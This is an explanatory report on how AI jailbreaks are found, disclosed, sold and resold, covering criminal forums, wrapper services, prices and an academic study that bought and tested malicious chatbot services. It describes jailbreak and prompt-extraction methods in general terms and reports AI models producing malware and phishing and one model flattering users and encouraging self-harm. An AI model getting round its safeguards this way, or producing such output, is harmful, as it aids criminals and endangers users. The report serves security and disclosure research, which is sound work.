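# Undisclosed AI jailbreaks in criminal forums and private markets

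## Jailbreaks and what becomes of them once found

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes an AI model do what its safety restrictions should prevent. Academic researchers, hobbyists, professional testers and criminals all find jailbreaks. Some publish the method or report it to the company that built the model. Others keep it to themselves or sell it on criminal forums and in private deals, so the people who judge the safety of AI models may never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

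### Guardrails and how a jailbreak gets past them

The restrictions on a model are called guardrails, and developers build them in layers. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Filters, which companies usually call classifiers, are smaller AI systems that read the user's input and the model's output and end the exchange when either looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output filter, built at Anthropic, that scores a reply as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. Developers also search their logs for patterns of misuse and ban the users responsible. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks, and it relies on each layer to catch what the others miss.

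Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then jailbreaks it by asking for a letter in which the detective tells her sister about the closed case, and the letter names the murderer. An output filter with a list of culprits would have caught this, and account monitoring would probably catch a reader who requested forty such letters in an evening. If the letter trick works only for this novel, the jailbreak is narrow, but if it works for nearly every novel in the library, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most forbidden requests.

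Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that defeats the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and also yields detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert attempting a long technical process needs help at every step and cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use. To test their filters, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

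Other testers define "universal" differently. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit testing group FAR.AI, count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 test requests in a single domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The industry has no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks either, though Anthropic published a draft of one for hacking-related jailbreaks in July 2026. So a seller can call a jailbreak "universal" without meeting any agreed standard.

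### Hosted models, open-weight models and repair

Whether anyone can repair a flaw depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can log use and change the guardrails for everyone at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files (the "weights", the numbers that training produced) and run the model where the developer can't monitor its use or change its guardrails.

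Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly one reported jailbreak can change a hosted model for every user. The company released it on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The model was available again by July 1, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic classed the flaw as minor because every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration, while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described its severity as contested.

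Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, its developer has no central point from which to monitor its use and no way to retract it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a hosted model that its developer rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download over three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

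The same split exists in the criminal market. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, from June 2025, describes two chatbots on sale on one criminal forum. One passed its users' requests to Grok, which xAI hosts, so xAI could in principle recognise the hidden instructions and cut off access. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, which its operators could run on their own machines.

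Users of open-weight models often don't need a jailbreak. Fine-tuning, which is further training on suitable examples, removes the refusals, and people have already published thousands of open-weight models altered in this way. An uncensored model is one that never had refusal training or has had it removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which is harder to do when a hosting company is monitoring them.

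A secret jailbreak is therefore worth most against a hosted model, where its value depends on staying secret. Even after it is discovered, the repair may be partial. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly, because developers patch widely circulated ones, but found that the underlying trick often still works when reworded.

### The public record

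The public record of AI flaws consists of research papers, collections of jailbreak prompts, results of bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to find flaws), incident databases and developers' own reports. Contests add to it. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported on a public competition with $300,000 in prizes for methods that jailbreak models from leading companies. Informal channels such as social media, forums and chat servers also contribute. Timm and colleagues drew their test material largely from these channels, published papers and code repositories.

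A public report can document jailbreaks without explaining how to carry them out. The public version of the FAR.AI report gives the number of successful jailbreaks per model but leaves out operational details, which go to developers, governments and established researchers. The count is the useful part for readers who want to know how well a model resists jailbreaks.

### Five fates of one finding

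A student working alone who finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model could post it on X the same night. The developer would learn of it at the same time as everyone else, and anyone could misuse it until it was fixed. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write that many jailbreakers publish their jailbreaks this way.

She could also report it to the developer, if she can find a way to do so. In August 2026, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots of the responses, and received only an automated reply. The most open channel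 was Anthropic's for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which accepts reports from anyone, pays nothing, and lets the finder publish once the timing suits Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported its launch. A new route independent of the developers is FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at several US universities released in July 2026. It passes reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Reports made through these routes can enter the public record, which usually doesn't happen when the only response is an automated reply.

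For someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to make money from it legally, the obvious choice is a paid bounty programme, which requires a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones", while OpenAI's cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Reporting the flaw to the developer counts as disclosure and allows the developer to repair it, but adds nothing to the public record. It is also unclear whether the finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

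Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may have a reason to turn to the black market. The finder can sell the text of the prompt, but each buyer can then leak or resell it. Hiding the prompt inside a service and selling access keeps it secret, but every customer's request then passes through the AI developer's servers, where monitoring may pick it up. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool this way, on top of jailbroken Claude models.

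Or she tells nobody and uses it herself. The only trace then lies in the developer's logs, among an enormous number of ordinary conversations.

Jailbreaks with either of these last two outcomes make up the private stock, meaning the working jailbreaks known at a given time only to people who have not disclosed them. A jailbreak can leave this stock at any time through a leak, the developer's monitoring, or rediscovery, when someone else finds it independently.

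### Four goods under one name

Sellers use "jailbroken AI" to mean at least four different things, and confusing them is the easiest way to misjudge how many jailbreaks are privately held.

The student would be selling a secret technique, a way past the guardrails that neither the developer nor the public knows. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives full marks for discoverability to a technique that is already public and none to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique for sale is hard to place on that scale because it is hidden from the developer but available to anyone who pays.

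Buyers of a resold, publicly known jailbreak are paying for convenience. The product is usually a wrapper, a service that passes the user's requests to someone else's model (the backend model), often with a hidden jailbreak added. *Back to the Hype* (Ciancaglini and Sancho, 2024), a report for the security firm Trend Micro, traces a demonstration video for a product called BlackhatGPT to an interface that sent a jailbreaking prompt to OpenAI's servers. This design doesn't require a new flaw. But because a wrapper hides its prompt, neither customers nor outside researchers can tell from the advertisement whether the seller discovered something or copied it from a forum.

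An *uncensored model* has no guardrails to bypass, so there is no flaw to report to a developer. Luciferus is one example. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes it as a subscription alternative to jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Claude. In *Devil's advocate?*, the security firm Sophos' account of the service, "uncensored" means without the usual guardrails or ethical restrictions.

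*Access to someone's account* means a stolen or resold login. Google's threat analysts found logins for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at up to 97% off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Financial Times report. Some sellers replace an account free of charge if the developer bans it. Buyers get the same refusals as any paying customer. Cheap accounts help people try out jailbreaks, since they can replace a banned account for little or no money, but a login doesn't show them any flaw in the model.

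An advertisement for unrestricted AI involves an undisclosed flaw only if the product relies on a secret technique. A researcher who counted every such advertisement as a hidden jailbreak would overstate the number held privately, perhaps enormously.

New wordings of known tricks are hard to classify. A single expert at FAR.AI assembled 500 jailbreaks for Timm and colleagues, mostly from public ingredients. Of these, 385 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the exact prompts were new, a developer who had studied the public record could have defended against them, so it makes more sense to group them with known jailbreaks and keep "secret" for methods missing from that record. The same figures suggest that a secret jailbreak would fetch a price mainly for models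 that resist public tricks, since few people need one for the others.

### From shared prompts to a mixed market

Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from security firms such as Trend Micro, Sophos and Cato Networks, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Even so, the general outline of the trade is fairly clear.

- **Late 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of November, and users soon begin to share role-play prompts that tell it to act as a model without rules. The best known goes by the name "Do Anything Now". The prompts are free and in the open.
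- **2023.** The first branded criminal chatbots appear, led by WormGPT, which runs on an open-source model and closes after the journalist Brian Krebs identifies its creator. Imitators take over the name. Researchers at Indiana University, whose study Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, summarises, find services built in two ways: on uncensored open models, and on hosted models with a jailbreak added.
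- **2024.** Trend Micro presents its findings at the RSA security conference, as SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) records. Ciancaglini and Sancho give the new kind of offer a name, "jailbreak-as-a-service": paid access to a model that the seller has already jailbroken. A typical package combines an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, a promise of privacy and a prompt that the seller keeps up to date.
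- **2025.** The flood of new brands slows and a few durable sellers remain. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, conclude that most still exploit commercial models, since the uncensored ones that anyone can download are weaker. Xanthorox, whose operator claims to run a private model, appears in their tests to pass requests to mainstream ones.
- **2026.** Jailbroken hosted models, uncensored models and stolen accounts are on sale side by side. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports in August that Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals on the open web, resells jailbroken access to Grok. In December, Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) covers a study of one service's leaked source code. Behind the advertised "AI without restrictions" sat an open Mistral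 model with instructions to play that part, which is the role-play trick of late 2022 with a price attached.

None of these reports establishes how many sellers hold a technique that is missing from the public record. No one has directly measured the reporting rate, the share of discovered jailbreaks that reach that record, because people who keep a jailbreak secret do not report having it. The software industry has faced the same uncertainty for longer with zero-days, which are flaws known to someone but not yet to the software's maker.

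The harm from unreported jailbreaks depends on more than how many there are. A low reporting rate might do little damage if the missing jailbreaks are quickly rediscovered, or if a public one works just as well on the same model. But even a few unreported jailbreaks could be dangerous if they work on the best-defended models, and their absence may also make the rest of the record misleading.

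## What is offered for sale: counts of listings and prices

Adverts are the easiest part of the trade for outsiders to count, but the counts differ enormously. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched three criminal forums for listings that involve uncensored models and kept 32. Flashpoint, a firm that monitors criminal channels for its clients, reports more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI for the first half of 2026 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Most of the gap comes from what each team chose to count, and neither figure is a count of secret jailbreaks.

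### How 16,106 listings became 32

To study who uses uncensored models, Lin's team first searched for them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. A model's page there often records which older model and which training data its maker used. Starting with 1,218 models known to be uncensored, the researchers linked 17,104 models into a kind of family tree and trained a program to infer from a model's relatives whether it was uncensored too. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. The team tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored.

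The researchers drew 1,124 keywords from the names of these models, searched for them on three forums where earlier work had found criminal AI services, and collected 16,106 listings. They kept only those that also contained one of 145 terms related to language models, then checked the text and images of the remaining listings by hand. This left 32 listings, which mention 61 uncensored models.

The 0.2% is a share of the 16,106 listings returned by a search, not of all forum traffic. Many uncensored models have names that include ordinary words, such as Dolphin and Capybara, so searching by name probably brings in many unrelated posts.

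Twenty of the 32 listings (62.5%) promote applications. In the other twelve (37.5%), experienced users explain how to build a substitute at home instead of paying for an application. Together, these twelve listings recommend 60 models for the purpose.

The method finds only listings that name an open model on the team's list. It would miss sellers of jailbreaks for Claude or ChatGPT, and sellers who hide the backend model. The team came across one subscription role-play site that had renamed two open models to conceal their origin. Criminal forums also seem to carry fewer of these offers than the open web. The same researchers used ordinary directories of AI tools on the open web to find 52 sites that run on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

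### The market in 2026

Later evidence comes mostly from security firms. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) describes a loose mixture of wrappers, Telegram bots, packs of prompts, open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys (an API key lets a program use a hosted model, with usage billed to the key's owner). Rapid7 judges that most services do not use a model that criminals trained themselves. It treats all prices as indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them, and calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services.

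Subscriptions are the most visible product. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, describes MessiahGPT, a chatbot with 50 free questions and paid plans from $8 a month. Its operator claims to have trained a model from scratch with no ethical constraints. Trellix could not check this, but the claim seems doubtful at that price, since training a competitive model costs a great deal of money. Trellix also found APEX-AI, a service for hackers and card fraudsters at $100 a month. In the advert, its seller describes it as ordinary artificial intelligence.

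Luciferus, the subscription service that Sophos found in August, shows that an advert is weak evidence of what is for sale. According to Markovic, the forum post offers three tiers at $35, $55 and $75 a month, plus a private model at a negotiated price. The service's own website gives the tiers other names, prices them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14, and doesn't list the private model. The seller claims a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sophos could not confirm that, and suspects with low confidence that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Its researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. They received source code but did not run it, so whether it works is unknown.

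Sophos also explains that sellers might prefer this design because a developer's patch cannot disable an uncensored model that the seller runs. If sellers act on that reasoning, a growing share of adverts for "unrestricted AI" will not involve a flaw in anyone's guardrails.

**Accounts for vetted staff.** Some AI developers loosen restrictions on hacking-related work for security teams whose identities they have checked. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, from June 2026, describes a forum member who argued that such an account, from either OpenAI or Anthropic, had become the only stable option. He conceded that Fable 5 was smarter but said it was useless for their purposes if they couldn't get past its restrictions. Several others asked where to get a vetted account, and one of them claimed to have paid $500. A seller then advertised these accounts at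 $140 and raised the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not fully verify any of this.

An account of this kind involves no jailbreak, because the developer has deliberately relaxed the guardrails for its holder. Its $600 price is still weak evidence that reliable jailbreaks for the same models cost more than a chatbot subscription, since buyers probably wouldn't pay $600 otherwise. But buyers also want an account that the developer is less likely to ban, and a seller would claim "high demand" even if there were little.

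**Stolen ordinary accounts.** Trellix found a dealer who buys Claude session cookies in bulk. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a user logged in, and a thief who copies it can often get into the account without a password. The dealer pays $0.50 for a basic subscription whose allowance is nearly used up and $35 for the most expensive plan with at least half its allowance left. Another service resells API access at 65% below the official price and advertises that it adds no filters of its own, but the developer's guardrails still apply.

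**Jailbreak techniques.** Few of these offers are for techniques that get past a particular model's guardrails. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) looked for such offers in sources up to June 16 and found someone on Telegram who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but named no price. A member of another forum mentioned cheap jailbreak prompts sold through Telegram channels and bots.

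ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or its sibling Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. That absence means little, because Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. One Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics within a day of release, and posted the complete jailbreak file for free with a demonstration and an explanation.

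The largest count of jailbreak adverts comes from the Russian security firm RED Security, as reported in November by Третьяк (2026) in *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк*. The firm analysed more than 700,000 adverts for criminal AI tools from October 2025 to October 2026. Deepfakes made up 25% of them and jailbreak prompts 22%, or roughly 154,000. The most sought-after target was DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models that criminals consider relatively easy and cheap to jailbreak. This makes the total much less alarming, because public tricks are probably enough to jailbreak DeepSeek.

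In December, Kommersant reported prices of $60 to $700 for general-purpose models that sellers present as special hacking AI. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions to such services at $20 to $50.

### Prices by type of good

| Good | Price asked in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | "Low-cost" by one forum member's account; no figures in the offers for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | ZeroFox |
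| Chatbot subscriptions (wrappers, and models sold as uncensored) | From $8 a month (MessiahGPT) | Trellix |
| | $15 or $50 a month (a service using the WormGPT name) | ReliaQuest |
| | $22 to $75 a month (Luciferus, website and forum together) | Markovic |
| | $100 a month (APEX-AI) | Trellix |
| | $300 a month (Xanthorox) | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| General-purpose models sold as "hacker AI" | $60 to $700 | Kommersant |
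| Ordinary accounts | Up to 97% off | IT之家 |
| API keys and resold API access | 80% off; 65% off | ReliaQuest; Trellix |
| Accounts from programmes for vetted security staff | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| Custom builds of complete AI products | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices, and nobody outside the trade knows how many buyers paid them. The most expensive items are products built to order and access that the AI developer has approved. The table gives no dollar price for jailbreak prompts, the only item listed that could exploit a secret flaw.

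The listed subscriptions cost from $8 to $300 a month, but these prices don't correspond to any difference in quality that a buyer could verify. Google and Trend Micro both say that Xanthorox, the most expensive, relies on jailbroken commercial models.

### The afterlife of the WormGPT name

The original WormGPT launched in March 2023 and closed that August. Ciancaglini and Sancho found the name on several Telegram channels and on chatbots hosted by a public prompt-sharing site, and they think it extremely unlikely that any of these services descends from the original. One operation uses a variant of the name to seek investment in a "next-generation" model and claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the researchers doubt. Xanthorox is also linked to the brand, since its operator reportedly had a failed partnership with one of the groups using the name.

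Rapid7 describes WormGPT as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. The versions it examined share no code with the original and are often wrappers that add hidden instructions to Grok or Mixtral. FraudGPT, another brand from 2023, has shifted under the same name from a standalone model towards wrappers around jailbroken hosted models.

Counts by product name are unreliable when unrelated sellers share a name. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), which relays research by the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, calls WormGPT the market leader among AI models without guardrails. But unrelated sellers use that name, so there is no single product whose market share could be measured. A jump in posts about "WormGPT" might come from one new service, ten new services or a news story. It doesn't show which model answers the questions or whether any jailbreak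 is involved.

### What a count of mentions measures

Flashpoint counted 22 million posts "discussing or advertising" AI for criminal activities. That category includes adverts, questions about them, complaints that a product is a fraud, and repeat postings of the same advert. The description also tends to get narrower as others repeat the figure. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that criminal AI toolkits came up in more than 22 million posts, which sounds much closer to a count of products.

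Flashpoint's figures are hard to compare over time. An older brochure, *AI and Threat Intelligence*, reports 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months, or about half a million a month. The 2026 figure is about 3.7 million a month, seven times as many. But the older figure covers AI-related posts on underground sources, while the newer one covers posts about AI for crime. Unless the firm also monitored the same channels in both periods, readers can't separate growth in the trade from growth in the firm's coverage.

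Halcyon counted posts offering AI tools on Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. The count rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, which Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* under a headline about a surge. Unless Halcyon removed repeats, a few sellers could account for nearly all of the increase, since ten sellers each posting five times a day would produce 1,400 posts in the 28 days of February. The seller of vetted accounts that ReliaQuest described did post repeatedly, pasting the offer into several threads.

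A smaller sample can be more informative. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels that mention AI models and tools, few enough for analysts to sort by subject. In the companion article, *Dark AI* (2026), the firm reports that attacks using AI came up only in scattered posts before 2025, and that at least seven criminal forums now have threads devoted to them. This is decent evidence of growing interest among criminals, and the larger counts cannot support any stronger conclusion.

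Counts of mentions can understate activity as well as overstate it. Flashpoint's own analysts see more criminals running open-weight models locally, which leaves them less reliant on public forums to find or build a service. Criminals who do this well stop asking questions and buying subscriptions, so posts could fall while use of the tools rises. The number of posts could also rise because newcomers are posting more.

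### Why a good jailbreak rarely needs an advert

Economists of crime met this problem before chatbots existed. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 study by the Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, examined open chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins for a tiny fraction of their value. Other researchers had added up the adverts and concluded that the underground economy was enormous. Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone who could empty a bank account would sell the login so cheaply.

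"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver", a 2009 paper on online criminal markets, builds on a well-known economic argument about used cars, in which buyers can't tell good ones from bad. Cheating is common in an open criminal market, and a buyer can't inspect the goods or go to the police. Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but only one advert in ten is honest. A sensible buyer will offer no more than $100. A seller with a working jailbreak can do better by using it, or by selling it to someone who already trusts them, and so leaves the market. The share of honest adverts falls, buyers offer still less, and more honest sellers leave. The paper concludes that the open market is left mostly to newcomers and the people who cheat them, while organised groups deal among themselves. If so, totals based on adverts greatly exaggerate the trade.

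The holder of a good jailbreak has a further reason not to advertise it on the forums, where many security firms take screenshots that could alert the developer. The holder can also sell it privately or, for some models, claim a legal reward.

The leaked source code that Kommersant describes supports this argument. More than 4,000 people registered with the service and about 200 paid. It advertised automatic port scanning (probing a computer for ways in) and the generation of viruses that keep changing form, but it could do neither and essentially retold public articles about security. If each customer paid $60, the bottom of the price range for such services, the seller took in about $12,000 without discovering any jailbreak. Finding an undisclosed jailbreak would have taken effort, and customers could not have told from the advert whether the seller had one.

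Jailbreaks differ from bank logins in ways that weaken the parallel. A thief can empty an account only once, whereas the owner of a jailbreak can use it and sell it many times, and can keep it hidden by selling access to a wrapper. Jailbreak sellers therefore have a more plausible reason to sell than sellers of bank logins had in 2009. Buyers can also test a chatbot before they pay. MessiahGPT offers 50 free questions, and a service called DarkGPT offers three, according to Trellix. Some sellers also have reviews and reputations to protect. All of this should drive out complete frauds.

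It does much less to reward a secret jailbreak, because customers can rarely tell from a free trial whether the jailbreak behind the chat window is new or copied. They might notice if the answers were clearly better than those from open models, and sellers with access to the best hosted models could then charge extra. Trim's Claude-based hacking tool, which Mascellino reported in July, may be an example.

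## What buyers get: products bought, tested and taken apart

Customers can rarely tell from a free trial where a product's answers come from, but researchers can often find out by reading its code and watching its network traffic. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt in *Malla*, the Indiana University study that Iyer summarised, buying what they could on criminal markets in 2023. "Malla" is short for "malicious LLM applications". An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

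### Fourteen services, nine deliveries

The Indiana team searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. The researchers sorted the listings with GPT-4, then checked the text and images by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a criminal AI service, covering 14 services from 11 sellers.

With approval from their university's ethics board, the researchers asked each seller for a free sample and paid only if they didn't get one. They obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them free. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT took payment in cryptocurrency and sent nothing, although their websites promised access by automatic email. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused the sale. The researchers also failed to obtain DarkBARD. Forum users complained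 of being cheated over all five of these services except BlackhatGPT.

WormGPT still made money. The team found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that only WormGPT used. Public transaction records show that the two addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Nearly all of the money, $26,783, came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging about $990. The 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27.

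The team checked that the amounts fitted the service's prices, but the Ethereum average is far below €60, the lowest monthly price that *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives for the original service. Some of these transfers were therefore probably not ordinary subscriptions. The period also runs five weeks past August 8, when WormGPT's owners shut it down. People paid $28,325 for what was sold as WormGPT, but we can't tell from that total how many of them got a working product.

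### Finding the model behind the brand

The researchers identified each product's backend model in different ways, depending on how the seller delivered it. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed that they sent requests to Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, two older OpenAI models. For web-based services, the researchers monitored the data passing between their browser and the site. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and a separate setting for a jailbreak. XXXGPT had a demonstration version on a public hosting site that displays which model each chatbot uses.

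The models behind three services, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, remained uncertain, so the team trained a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. They sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, varied how random the answers were, and gathered 15,114 responses as training material. On responses held back from training, the classifier's precision (the share of its attributions to a model that were correct) and recall (the share of a model's answers that it recognised) were both 87%, averaged across the six models. It attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model.

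The classifier has to pick one of six candidate models, so it would be wrong about any service that used a model outside those six. Its results here agree with the network traffic and the services' own descriptions, so an error is unlikely. One table in the paper lists EscapeGPT among the services built on uncensored models, but the traffic, the classifier and the jailbreak prompt the team later recovered all point to GPT-3.5.

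The researchers identified the backends of seven services, six of which ran on OpenAI models. They describe two other services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, as jailbreak prompts.

WolfGPT and Evil-GPT contained no jailbreak. They passed the customer's request to OpenAI's Davinci models without adding any prompt, and the researchers class both models as uncensored. Buyers were paying for an ordinary OpenAI product under another name. When OpenAI retired the two models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. The websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT also closed, and by March 2024 only four of the nine services were still running.

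### Free versions on public sites

The team also looked at two sites, Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can write instructions for an existing model and publish the result as a chatbot. A keyword search returned 749 chatbots, and an automatic filter flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers asked these for malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and fake login pages. They made each request three times and kept any chatbot that produced usable output at least once. This left 198 "projects", 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4, 16 on Anthropic's Claude models and two on an open-weight model.

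On FlowGPT, these free projects averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site's main page.

The researchers reported their findings to Poe, FlowGPT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Poe replied and asked for the names of the projects, but FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, months after the reports, 150 of the 198 projects were still online (87 on Poe and 63 on FlowGPT). The researchers could not tell whether their reports had caused any of the removals. The hosts could have deleted all of these chatbots without fixing a model, so the delay had little to do with technical difficulty.

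### Uneven goods

The team measured quality by sending each of 31 malicious requests to each product three times. When a request called for code, they counted the replies that compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into a running program.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What produced the answers | Code requests with a reply that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% |
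| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% |

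Higher prices did not reliably buy better quality. BadGPT cost twelve times as much as Evil-GPT and performed much worse. Jailbreaks often worked poorly. Three of the four best services ran on models that needed no jailbreak, whereas only 14% of XXXGPT's replies to code requests contained any code. The exception was EscapeGPT, whose code, when it compiled, was never flagged by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.

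Code that compiles and passes a virus scan may still do nothing harmful, so two security professionals examined 30 such programs from the paid services and free projects. They found that 26 were real attack tools and four were harmless.

In two of their demonstrations, sellers asked for programs that exploit particular published flaws in call-centre software. As a harder test, the researchers installed the vulnerable software and asked all nine services for these programs. They received 50, of which 22 compiled, and none of those worked. More than a third only printed a description of the flaw, and as many only downloaded a web page about it. On a training platform of deliberately vulnerable programs, seven of 39 generated exploits succeeded, so the services could write simple attacks of the right general type.

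The phishing material was no better than what criminals already had. The team showed emails and web pages to 83 people in the United States and asked which looked fraudulent. Participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails the AI products wrote, against 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. For web pages, the figures were 73% and 58%. The test left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot fraud, so the rates would differ in real life.

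These findings all describe 2023 models. A wrapper is only as capable as the model behind it, so a service with the same design could do far more damage with a 2026 model.

### Where the jailbreaks came from

The team collected 182 jailbreak prompts. Only three came from paid services, CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT, while 127 were displayed on the pages of 143 free projects. The team recovered the other 52 from 54 projects that hid their prompts, using a known trick that gets a chatbot to repeat its instructions. In a test on the projects with visible prompts, the trick worked in 93% of cases and returned text close to the original.

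They then compared these prompts with 744 public ones from earlier academic collections and concluded that the two sets had similar meanings. If so, the sellers were mostly reselling material that was already public. This is the study's most important conclusion for estimating the private stock of jailbreaks, but the evidence for it varies in quality.

The comparison of the texts themselves is weak. It lists the ten most characteristic words in each group, and the paid services' prompts share three with the public ones: "chatgpt", "openai" and "unethical". Almost any prompt meant to jailbreak ChatGPT would use those words, whether copied or original.

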